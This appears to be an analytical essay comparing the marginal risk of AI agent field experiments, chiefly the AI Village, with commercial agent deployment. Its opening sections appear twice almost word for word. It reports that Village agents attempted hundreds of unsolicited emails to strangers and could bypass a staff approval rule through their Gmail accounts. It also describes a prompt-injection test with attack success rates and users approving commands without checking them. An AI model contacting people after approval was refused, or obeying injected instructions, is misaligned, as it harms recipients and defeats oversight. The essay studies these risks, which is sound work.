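# Marginal risk of AI agent field experiments compared with commercial agent deployment

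## Field experiments, commercial agents and the meaning of marginal risk

An AI agent field experiment is a study in which researchers let AI agents act on live internet services, or among real people, to observe how the agents behave. Some last days, and one has run for more than a year. The agents usually have their own accounts and a loosely stated goal, and their actions can reach people who never agreed to take part in research. Companies already sell agents that browse, send messages and run code on the same internet, so how worrying a field experiment is depends partly on its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what is already there.

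### Agents and scaffolds

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions as well as producing text. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The FAQ *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, June 2026) describes the loop used in the AI Village, a field experiment that the research project AI Digest has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with information about its situation and a menu of tools. The model replies in a fixed format with one choice, such as typing text, clicking at certain coordinates or posting in the group chat. A server carries out that choice on the agent's computer, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt, and the model chooses again.

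The scaffold also manages the agent's memory. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and a few hours of clicking would reach that limit. So after every 40 actions, the software encourages the agent to write notes on what to remember, and the next session starts with those notes in the prompt. The agent must shorten the notes when they grow too long. They carry over from one goal to the next indefinitely.

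Binksmith points out that the models themselves are the ones people use in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. AI Digest also checked whether its scaffold made much difference by adding a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that ran in a scaffold built on Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. Over four months, the staff noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies. This was a general impression of only one model, and nothing was measured, but it suggests that raw capability is probably not the main difference between a field experiment and a commercial agent. They more likely differ in the agents' affordances (the accounts, money, code execution, internet access and running time available to them), the goals people give them, and the safeguards that limit them (refusal training, classifiers, approval steps and monitoring).

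### Where agents run

Most people who encounter AI agents do so through commercial deployment, in which companies offer agents to customers or the public as a product or service. This includes agents that users assemble from such products. Nobody has a good overall picture of this activity. Best Practice AI's *AI Intelligence Brief* (2026) summarises a preprint by Merlin Stein, who analysed 177,436 tools for agents dating from late 2024 to early 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of them. Stein writes in the abstract that developers, researchers and governments lack an understanding of how people currently use agents. A count of tools cannot provide this, because it doesn't show how many agents used each tool or what they did with it.

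AI companies and their contractors also run agents internally for training and evaluation. They intend these runs to stay contained, usually in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching outside systems. This intention distinguishes internal runs from field experiments, which deliberately put agents in contact with outside systems.

Many field experiments are also open-world evaluations. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for evaluations on long, messy, real-world tasks, where evaluators read a few runs closely instead of scoring hundreds of tasks automatically, as a conventional benchmark would. The classification considers whether the agent meets live users or services, how long and complex the task is, how few tasks there are, whether humans may help with incidental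 obstacles, and whether the evaluators rely on the logs. No single feature is decisive. Anthropic's project in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler qualifies even though the agents worked in a sandbox, so it is an open-world evaluation but not a field experiment. Anthropic's use of agents to find security holes in Firefox took place in a real setting but does not qualify, because the main aim was to ship fixes.

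Field experiments differ in whom they affect. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude-based agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real customers and real money. Kapoor and his co-authors had an agent build an iPhone app and take it through Apple's review, which cost about $1,000 over ten days. The outsiders affected were Apple's reviewers. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes an unrelated project in which participants verified their identity with a one-time code and connected a personal agent to their own Telegram account. Those people chose to deal with an agent, unlike someone who opens an unexpected email from one, so the AI Village is the more useful test case.

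### The AI Village

Whenever a leading company releases a new top model, AI Digest adds it to the Village, so the agents come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. Each agent has its own Linux computer, where it can install anything, a Google Workspace account with Gmail, and a GitHub account for storing code. Many websites accept a Google account as a login, and some agents have used theirs to join Substack, Twitter and Printful, a service that prints and ships merchandise. The agents also share a web-hosting service where they can put websites and databases online. They talk to one another in a group chat, which the staff usually split into two rooms so that the newest models work apart from the older ones.

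AI Digest usually sets the agents a new goal each Monday by posting a message in the chat. Goals have included organising an event, opening merchandise stores, reducing global poverty and playing a chess tournament, and the agents occasionally pick their own. Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer and writes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, published in Asterisk in August 2026, that a goal lasts one to three weeks. She compares the Village to a "field site" and says it is not a controlled experiment.

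The staff try to intervene little. In June 2026 Binksmith estimated that they send one message to launch the goal and perhaps one to four steering messages over a 20-hour week. When agents stray from the goal, the staff sometimes correct them but often just watch. Members of the public could write in the chat until August 2025, and some trolled the agents. AI Digest then closed the chat to them to see what the agents would do unprompted.

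AI Digest has a stricter rule for contacting strangers, which it introduced after noticing that agents tended to overestimate how much people would value hearing from them. Before contacting real people or posting on websites meant for humans, an agent must submit the recipient and the text to staff, who approve the request only if the message would provide substantial value to the recipient. Replies to people who wrote first and messages to other AI agents outside the Village are exempt. Binksmith describes the rule as an instruction to the agents, accompanied by a tool. An agent whose request is rejected is told not to go ahead, but it could still email the person because its Gmail account keeps working.

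The Village has grown quickly, so any figure for its size needs a date. According to AI Digest's timeline, it moved to four hours a day on 22 October 2025. A copy of the FAQ on the project's newsletter, AI Village, stored on 27 July 2026, lists eight hours a day. The table's fourth column shows agent-hours (one agent running for one hour) over a five-day week, calculated by multiplying the number of agents by daily hours and five days. These figures are closer to upper limits than measurements, because agents sometimes stop early.

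| Date | Agents | Hours per weekday | Agent-hours per week | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4 | 2 | 40 | Kozobarich |
| June 2026 | over 15 | 4 | over 300 | Binksmith |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 | 1,080 | Kozobarich |

That is a 27-fold increase in sixteen months. The reported cost has also risen. Kapoor and colleagues' survey of evaluations up to March 2026 listed the Village's cost at roughly $50,000 a year, whereas the June FAQ gives about $10,000 a month. The July copy repeats the monthly figure but still mentions a 20-hour week, so the figure probably applies to the smaller Village. Some supporters want a much bigger one. *My pitch for the AI Village* announces a decision to donate $100,000 and makes a self-described wild guess that funders should be spending $4 million a year on it.

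### Marginal risk as a difference between two worlds

Take a world in which some activity goes ahead, and the same world without it. The marginal risk of the activity is the difference:

marginal risk = risk in the world with the activity − risk in the same world without it

The second term is the baseline, which includes everything that would happen without the experiment, including later changes such as next year's growth in commercial agents. The difference can be negative if an experiment leads other people to prevent more harm than it causes. It can also be large, though readers of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology took "marginal" to mean "minor". Its authors explained in the comments that they meant risk compared with other technology, whatever the size of that risk.

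The term "marginal risk" entered AI policy through a dispute about open models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, traces the idea to a policy brief that urged practitioners to judge open models relative to closed ones or to older technologies. The US government then used the idea in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), which treats the risks of open models as marginal risks throughout. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, wrote the report because an executive order of October 2023 required one on open weights.

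Under NTIA's *Background* chapter, a risk counts as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, if it is greater than the risk from non-AI technology or from lesser AI models, and if future releases would add it to the risk from open models already in circulation. NTIA warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. It found the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended monitoring. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA officials as writing that quantifying marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of what models could do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends assessing marginal risk for open weights, and reports that most evaluations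 still fail to compare models systematically with a baseline.

NTIA's first condition does not fit field experiments well. Someone who writes spam with an open model might well have used a closed one instead, so it makes sense to ask which carries more risk per use. But a field experiment mostly adds agent-hours that nobody would otherwise have run. If its agents are as risky per hour as a commercial product, the experiment has no marginal risk by NTIA's test, but it has some under the two-worlds definition because more agents are running. I suspect that people who disagree about experiments are sometimes just using different tests.

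## Field experiments, commercial agents and the meaning of marginal risk

An AI agent field experiment is a study in which researchers let AI agents act on live internet services, or among real people, to observe them. Some last days, and one has run for more than a year. The agents usually have their own accounts and a loosely stated goal, and their actions can affect people who never agreed to take part in research. Companies already sell agents that browse, send messages and run code on the same internet. How worrying a field experiment is therefore depends partly on its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what is already there.

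### Agents and scaffolds

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions as well as producing text. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. One example is the AI Village, a field experiment that the research project AI Digest has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. *How the AI Village works*, the project's FAQ (Binksmith, June 2026), describes the loop. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with some information about its situation and a menu of tools. The model replies in a fixed format with one choice, such as typing some text, clicking at certain coordinates or posting in the group chat. A server carries out that choice on the agent's computer, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt, and the model chooses again.

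The scaffold also manages the agent's memory. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and a few hours of clicking would exceed that limit. So after every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to write notes on what to remember, and the next session starts with those notes in the prompt. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next indefinitely.

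Binksmith points out that the agents run on the same models people use in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. AI Digest also checked whether its scaffold made much difference by adding a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. Over four months, the staff noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies. This is a general impression of one model, not a measurement, but it suggests that raw capability is probably not the main difference between field experiments and commercial agents. They more likely differ in the agents' affordances (the accounts, money, code execution, internet access and running time available to them), the goals people give them, and their safeguards (refusal training, classifiers, approval steps and monitoring).

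### Where agents run

Most people who encounter an AI agent probably do so through commercial deployment, in which companies offer agents to customers or the public as a product or service. This includes agents that users assemble from such products. Nobody has a good picture of this activity as a whole. Best Practice AI's *AI Intelligence Brief* (2026) summarises a preprint by Merlin Stein, who analysed 177,436 agent tools dating from late 2024 to early 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of them. Stein writes in the abstract that developers, researchers and governments lack an understanding of how people currently use agents. A count of tools is not enough to provide it, because it doesn't show how many agents used each tool or what they did with it.

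AI companies and their contractors also run agents internally, for training and evaluation. They intend to contain these runs, usually in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching outside systems. That intention distinguishes internal runs from field experiments, which are meant to bring agents into contact with outside systems.

Many field experiments are also open-world evaluations, a term from *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) for long, messy, real-world tasks that evaluators judge by reading a few runs closely. Conventional benchmarks instead score a large set of tasks automatically. The paper classifies evaluations by whether the agent meets live users or services, how long and complex the task is, how few tasks there are, whether humans may help with incidental obstacles, and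 whether the evaluators rely on the logs. No single feature is decisive. An Anthropic project in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler qualifies even though the agents worked in a sandbox, so it is an open-world evaluation but not a field experiment. Anthropic's use of agents to find security holes in Firefox took place in a real setting but does not qualify, because the main aim was to ship fixes.

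Field experiments differ in whom they affect. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude-based agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real customers and real money. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build an iPhone app and take it through Apple's review, which cost about $1,000 over ten days and involved Apple's reviewers as outsiders. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a project, unrelated to the AI Village, in which participants verified their identity with a one-time code and connected a personal agent to a private Telegram bot. The AI Village is a more useful test case because, unlike those participants, someone who opens an unexpected email from an agent has not chosen to deal with one.

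### The AI Village

The non-profit Sage built the Village, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who looked into the project after one of its agents sent an unsolicited email at Christmas 2025. The staff add each new top model from a leading company when it is released, so the agents run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. Each agent has its own Linux computer, on which it may install anything, a Google Workspace account with Gmail, and a GitHub account for storing code. Many websites accept the Google account as a login, and some agents have used it to join Substack, Twitter and the merchandise service Printful. The agents can also put websites and databases online. They talk to one another in a group chat, which the staff usually split into two rooms so that the newest models work apart from the older ones.

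AI Digest usually sets a new goal each Monday by posting a message in the chat. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Asterisk magazine, August 2026) that goals last one to three weeks. They have included organising an event, opening merchandise stores, reducing global poverty and playing a chess tournament, and the agents occasionally pick their own. Kozobarich compares the project to a "field site" and says it is not a controlled experiment.

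The staff try to intervene little. In June 2026 Binksmith estimated that they send one message to launch the goal and perhaps one to four more to steer the agents over a 20-hour week. Members of the public could write in the chat until August 2025, and some trolled the agents. AI Digest then closed the chat to the public to see what the agents would do unprompted. When agents stray from the goal, the staff sometimes correct them but often just watch.

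AI Digest introduced an approval step after noticing that agents tended to overestimate how much people would value hearing from them. Before contacting real people or posting on websites for humans, an agent must submit the recipient and the text, and staff approve the request only if the message should provide substantial value to the recipient. Replies to people who wrote first are exempt, as are messages to AI agents outside the Village. According to Binksmith, agents receive the rule as an instruction, along with a tool for requesting approval. An agent whose request is rejected is told not to go ahead, but it could still send the message from its Gmail account.

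The Village has grown quickly, so any figure for its size needs a date. It moved to four hours a day on 22 October 2025, according to AI Digest's timeline, and was running eight hours a day as of 27 July 2026, according to a later copy of the FAQ on the project's newsletter, AI Village. The agent-hours in the table (one agent running for one hour) are the number of agents multiplied by their running hours over a five-day week. Agents sometimes stop early, so these figures are closer to upper limits than measurements.

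| Date | Agents | Hours per weekday | Agent-hours per week | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4 | 2 | 40 | Kozobarich |
| June 2026 | over 15 | 4 | over 300 | Binksmith |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 | 1,080 | Kozobarich |

That is a 27-fold increase in sixteen months. The budget has grown as well. Kapoor and colleagues' survey of evaluations up to March 2026 listed the Village's cost at roughly $50,000 a year, whereas the June FAQ gives about $10,000 a month. The July copy repeats the monthly figure but still mentions a 20-hour week, so the figure probably dates from when the Village was smaller. *My pitch for the AI Village*, whose author decided to donate $100,000, offers $4 million a year as a wild guess at the right level of funding.

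### Marginal risk as a difference between two worlds

Take a world in which some activity goes ahead, and the same world without it. The marginal risk of the activity is the difference:

marginal risk = risk in the world with the activity − risk in the same world without it

The second term is the baseline. It includes everything that would happen anyway, such as next year's growth in commercial agents, so it is not the same as the situation before the experiment began. The difference can be negative if an experiment leads other people to prevent more harm than it causes. It can also be large. After some readers took "marginal" to mean "minor", the newsletter AI as Normal Technology explained in the comments that it meant risk compared with other technology, whatever the size of that risk.

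In AI policy, the term "marginal risk" is familiar mainly from a dispute about open models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, cites a policy brief that invited practitioners to judge open models relative to closed ones or to older technologies. A US executive order of October 2023 required a report on open weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, prepared. NTIA received 332 public comments, and most of those that addressed the question supported a marginal analysis. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) adopts one.

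NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, exceeds the risk from non-AI technology or lesser AI models, and comes from future releases, beyond the risk from open models already in circulation. NTIA also warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended monitoring. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that quantifying marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult", even with perfect forecasts of model performance. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends the approach for open weights, but reports that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with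 a baseline.

NTIA's first condition does not fit field experiments well. Someone who writes spam with an open model might well have used a closed one instead, so it makes sense to ask which is worse per use. But a field experiment mostly adds agent-hours that nobody would otherwise have run. If its agents are exactly as risky per hour as a commercial product, the experiment has no marginal risk by NTIA's test, but it has some under the two-worlds definition because more agents are running. People who disagree about experiments may sometimes just be using different tests.

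### Six steps, tried on unwanted email

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk, drawing on threat modelling in computer security. They designed it for intentional misuse of openly released model weights, such as phishing or disinformation, rather than for agents. A developer cannot recall an open model or see what people do with it, whereas researchers running a field experiment can log what the agents do and switch them off. Harm in an experiment may also come from an agent that pursues a harmless goal badly, without any malicious person involved. The steps still apply to field experiments once adjusted for these differences, and unwanted contact with strangers is a convenient threat to test them on.

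Analysts first identify the threat, meaning who might do what to whom, by what means and with what resources. Here the threat is that an agent with a Gmail account looks up people it has no connection with and writes to them because attention helps it reach a goal, such as raising money or finding users for a game. The harm ranges from wasting a minute of a recipient's time to leading them to act on a false claim. These harms are better assessed separately, and Kapoor and colleagues complain that cybersecurity researchers often lump different threats together.

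The next consideration is the baseline, the risk that exists without the activity in question, which is already substantial. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, a trade commentary, calls cold outreach "an attention tax" that AI has made easier to impose. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published on 2 September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced two unsolicited emails whose senders described themselves as autonomous AI agents. One sender claimed to have 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. A commenter suspected that a human was behind the emails, and Schneier agreed that this was possible. If that sender's story is true, the email came from someone's private experiment with a commercial model, so the baseline already includes amateur experiments.

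Analysts next list the existing defences, such as spam filters and tests that block automated sign-ups, but these may not help much here. AI as Normal Technology argued in its newsletter's comments that the text of a phishing email need not contain anything suspicious, because the malicious part is the link or attachment. A polite, individually written message with neither would presumably be even harder for a filter to catch.

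The next step is to assess the evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk an activity adds after accounting for existing risks and defences. Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention that the Village's agents attempted to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Those messages would presumably not exist without the Village, so nearly all of them are additional, but they are also a tiny share of the world's unwanted email. Much of the argument depends on which of these facts people emphasise. The 2024 framework also allows hypothetical baselines, and an obvious one is the same Village without outgoing email. Against that baseline, all the risk from outreach is additional, and AI Digest would have to explain what it learns from the outreach that it could not learn otherwise.

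The fifth step concerns how easily people could defend against the new risk. AI Digest can read each proposed message before it goes out, which is feasible with a few dozen agents, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding a second agent that flags anomalies in real time. A company with ordinary customers has fewer options. AI as Normal Technology notes that a model that refused to write personalised, persuasive emails would constantly turn away marketers with legitimate business. An experimenter who uses these safeguards can therefore defend against this threat more easily than a vendor can.

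Last, analysts state their uncertainties and assumptions. Nobody seems to know how many unsolicited messages commercial agents send. The approval step works only if agents obey it, and AI Digest concedes that its staff miss or don't investigate much of what happens in the Village. Each new model also changes how the agents behave, so last year's evidence becomes outdated.

Using this procedure, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They also checked seven earlier studies against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They acknowledge that the framework has no way of weighing benefits against risks, leaves out what is lost by not going ahead, and cannot deal with risks that nobody has thought of. These omissions are a drawback for field experiments,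 which are run in large part to find unforeseen problems.

There are three main positions on whether researchers should run field experiments with AI agents. One is that the experiments add very little risk, because companies already sell far more agents that act online. Critics answer that experimenters deliberately give agents autonomy and resources that ordinary commercial agents don't have, so the size of the commercial market is a poor guide to the experiments' danger. Others defend the experiments by arguing that, without open-world study, society would learn about the risks of agents only by experiencing them.

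## The view that research runs add little risk

There may be no published text that sets out in full the argument that research runs add little to the risk from commercial agents. It can be reconstructed from Binksmith's FAQ, which describes the models, supervision and openness of the AI Village, and from companies' own reports on how customers use agents:

1. Commercial agents already act online in vast numbers.
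2. People already let these agents work with a lot of autonomy.
3. Experiments mostly use the same released models, with the same safeguards.
4. Experiments are few, and researchers watch them and publish what happens.

Therefore, experiments add little risk.

Commercial agents run whether or not an experiment takes place, so their number has little direct effect on the risk the experiment adds. Their track record supports the view better. If agents have already run for an enormous number of hours and done little harm, then an hour of similar activity is probably not very dangerous, and another thousand hours a week won't add much risk. Whether the activity is similar depends on the agents' autonomy, models and safeguards. Good oversight would be a reason to expect an experiment's hours to be safer than average.

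### How many commercial agents act online

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, announced that automated systems were making 57.4% of requests for web content (PPC Land, 2026). The sample is very large, since Cloudflare's network carries over 20% of the web, but the figure counts all bots, and most bots are not agents. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare blog post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, presents automated traffic overtaking human traffic as a milestone for "agent traffic". The same post reports that 52% of requests from crawlers were for AI training, and a program that downloads pages in bulk for a training set is not choosing actions towards a goal.

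The percentage also depends on what counts as traffic. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) used Cloudflare's data for all HTTP requests, including requests for a page's images and scripts as well as the page itself. Bots of every kind made 35.49% of those requests between July and September 2026.

*The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), published by HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, distinguishes crawlers that collect training data, scrapers that fetch current information for AI products, and autonomous agents that navigate pages, fill in forms and carry out transactions. Agents made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. Their traffic had grown by 7,851% in a year, which Fortune (2026) cited as evidence of a surge, but HUMAN Security notes that it started from a very low base. The data cover only the company's customers,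 and the company identifies operators partly by what the visiting software declares about itself, which can be false.

HUMAN Security's monthly bulletin, *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), reports that agent traffic grew by 27% in August 2026. The largest sources were the Comet browser (40.7%), Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome (22%) and ChatGPT Agent (19.8%). About 80% of the activity was on product and search pages, a category that includes reading articles, and 2.1% was on checkout and payment pages. The growth may not be universal, since Akamai, another network operator, saw agent activity fall in nearly every industry after the 2025 Cyber Week sales.

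None of this shows how many agents there are, because one agent can make thousands of requests in an afternoon while another might open a single page.

Counts of users are a little closer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The sessions were a sample, so Claude Code must have had at least that many users over the period. Users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to the paper. However, 56% of the sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code, or coordinating other agents that do so. Much of that work presumably stays in the user's own files, where it cannot bother anyone else.

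OpenClaw is a consumer product that looks more like a field experiment. The open-source personal assistant runs on the user's device and connects to the messaging services they already use. The programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), developers designed the software to run continuously, and its agents can execute commands and use outside services with broad permissions on the computer.

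OpenClaw's popularity is easier to document than its use. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) gives about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks by 26 August 2026, but a star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code. A February profile in Fortune (2026) mentioned 2 million visitors to the project in one week. None of these figures measures how many agents are running.

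Security companies have counted OpenClaw installations by scanning the internet for them. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) found 21,639 on 31 January 2026 by searching for the title of OpenClaw's control page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard found 40,214 a few days later, across 28,663 internet addresses. A write-up on longform.social says Censys counted 63,070 on 31 March. The scans used different methods, so the rise is not purely growth. They also detect only installations that owners have left exposed. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so every count misses installations where the user never changed that setting. The real total is probably higher, although some of the exposed installations may have been idle.

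The claim that there are "millions of agents acting online" is plausible, but none of these measurements establishes it. They do show that hundreds of thousands of people use one coding agent and that there are tens of thousands of exposed copies of one personal assistant, which is enough to support the premise about numbers. The main AI Village has 27 agents, and a side Village open to the public has another 11. The OpenClaw installations found on a single day in January outnumber these 38 agents by more than 500 to one.

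Total numbers are weak evidence about any particular kind of action. We learn almost nothing about what happens when an agent emails a stranger by watching one look up shoe prices. Most of the commercial record is product searches and software work, so it is much better evidence about experiments that involve those activities than about other experiments.

### How autonomous ordinary use is

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on how much freedom customers give their agents. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made through the interface that lets customers' software use Claude. Claude read the context of each call and estimated how risky the action was, how independently the agent was working and whether a human was involved. Anthropic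 cannot reliably connect these calls into longer tasks, so it also studied Claude Code, where it can follow the work from start to finish.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which used separate Claude Code data, found that sessions were very short on average, while the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour.

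In the sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% seemed to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. Humans seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex.

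These estimates have errors in both directions. When staff checked Claude's classifications by hand, they found that they sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the oversight figures as upper bounds. But a customer might review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. The study also left out any type of activity with too few customers, which would hide the most unusual uses. It could not always distinguish real actions from tests, and several of the riskiest clusters appeared to be security evaluations.

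Taken at face value, the figures count against the premise about autonomy. A typical commercial agent works for less than a minute and then waits for its user, while the Village's staff leave its agents alone for most of the week.

Research agents also have a different kind of autonomy from commercial ones. In the June study of Claude Code, Anthropic had a model sort the decisions in each session into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change and which commands to run). People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Each user message led to about ten agent actions on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred. Customers therefore mostly decide what the task is and leave much of how it is done to the agent. A Village agent told to reduce global poverty has to make both kinds of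 decision, and in some weeks the agents also choose the goal.

But the Claude Code data in both studies cover only interactive sessions with a person. The June study excludes non-interactive use but says it is a substantial share of activity. Scheduled and automated jobs presumably include much of the most autonomous commercial work, so the published figures probably overstate how closely commercial agents are supervised.

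Ordinary use has also changed since February. Claude Code used to ask for approval before each action by default, but new users turned on automatic approval for all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would replace most of these prompts for new sessions on individual and team plans from the 14th. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and lets the others proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. A 22 October update to the announcement extends the new default to most Claude apps.

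The announcement argues that human approval had already become a formality. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts caught only about 5%. Anthropic had a product change to justify, and people may be less careful in a test environment than with their own files. Even so, the result suggests that people often approved commands without properly checking them.

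I think the premise is false of typical commercial use but true of the most autonomous part of it, which is growing. Anthropic's examples of customers using auto mode include adobe.com pages and overnight research jobs, which run for long periods without anyone approving each step. OpenClaw is even more like the Village, because it runs continuously and may act through its owner's accounts. It is the commercial activity that most resembles a field experiment, but it also has the least data, and there are no comparable figures on how closely its owners supervise it.

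### Whether the models and safeguards are the same

The Village uses released models, and its scaffold doesn't seem to make them much more capable. Its safeguards may differ from those of a commercial product, though. Refusal training is part of the model, so it applies in any scaffold, and the Village's staff say they always run it with safeguards against cyber misuse switched on. But permission prompts and automated checks like auto mode belong to particular products, so anyone who builds their own scaffold has to replace them.

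The software around a model can greatly change how often attacks on it succeed. For the August announcement, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other content that the agent reads. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it ran with full access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 5.83% of the time when Codex reviewed its actions automatically. The model was the same in both cases, so the threefold reduction came from the software. Anthropic's own models did much better in the same test, but that comparison calls for caution because Anthropic paid for the test. Its funding is less of a concern when comparing two settings of a competitor's product.

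AI Digest has added an approval step for messages to strangers, which covers a different danger from auto mode. Auto mode mainly checks for destroyed data, leaked secrets and actions that go beyond what the user asked for. An ordinary customer's agent might have that automated check without anyone considering whether a recipient would want its email. Someone does consider this for a Village agent, at least when the agent follows its instructions, but Binksmith doesn't mention an automated check on each command. The two sets of safeguards may therefore be comparable in strength.

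Businesses that build their own agents on Claude are in much the same position as AI Digest. In August, auto mode was still optional for people who use Claude Code through Anthropic's developer interface, and a company with a different scaffold doesn't get it. Whether an experiment lacks normal commercial safeguards therefore depends on which commercial product it is compared with.

### Watching an experiment and supervising it

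The Village is much more open than a typical customer's agent. Anyone can watch it live, and AI Digest has made over a year of transcripts available to researchers. Every agent's prompt includes the address of a helpdesk run by the staff. If a commercial agent sends someone a strange email, the recipient usually has no public record to consult. Even the company behind the model may not be able to reconstruct what happened. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably group its customers' requests into sessions, and privacy rules prevent it from manually inspecting the data behind its study.

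However, openness mostly helps people learn from a problem afterwards. To stop a problem, someone has to notice it in time and be willing to intervene. An ordinary customer may do this better than a researcher, because the customer wants the job done properly and their own files are at risk. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, and one common reason is to correct it or supply missing technical context. The agent also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

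AI Digest's staff want to see what agents do when nobody steers them. This is sensible for research, but it means the staff may see an agent make a mistake and not correct it. They also miss a lot of what happens. Binksmith writes that the agents often don't read incoming email or act on it, so a person who replies to complain might not get an answer from the agent that wrote to them.

A helpdesk has a similar weakness, since it only works if an agent decides to use it. I would still rather have one, because it gives an agent stuck on an impossible task at least one legitimate thing to do next. An unattended commercial agent may not have that option if its owner is asleep.

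The claim that experiments are few seems right for those that organisations announce, but there is no register of experiments. Hobbyists can now give a personal AI assistant some money and a deadline and see what it does, and one of the emails that Schneier reproduced may be an example. The commercial product is then also the experiment, and it has no public logs or helpdesk. The argument that experiments are well overseen applies to those like the Village, and should not be extended to everyone who tries out an agent.

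### Which experiments the argument covers

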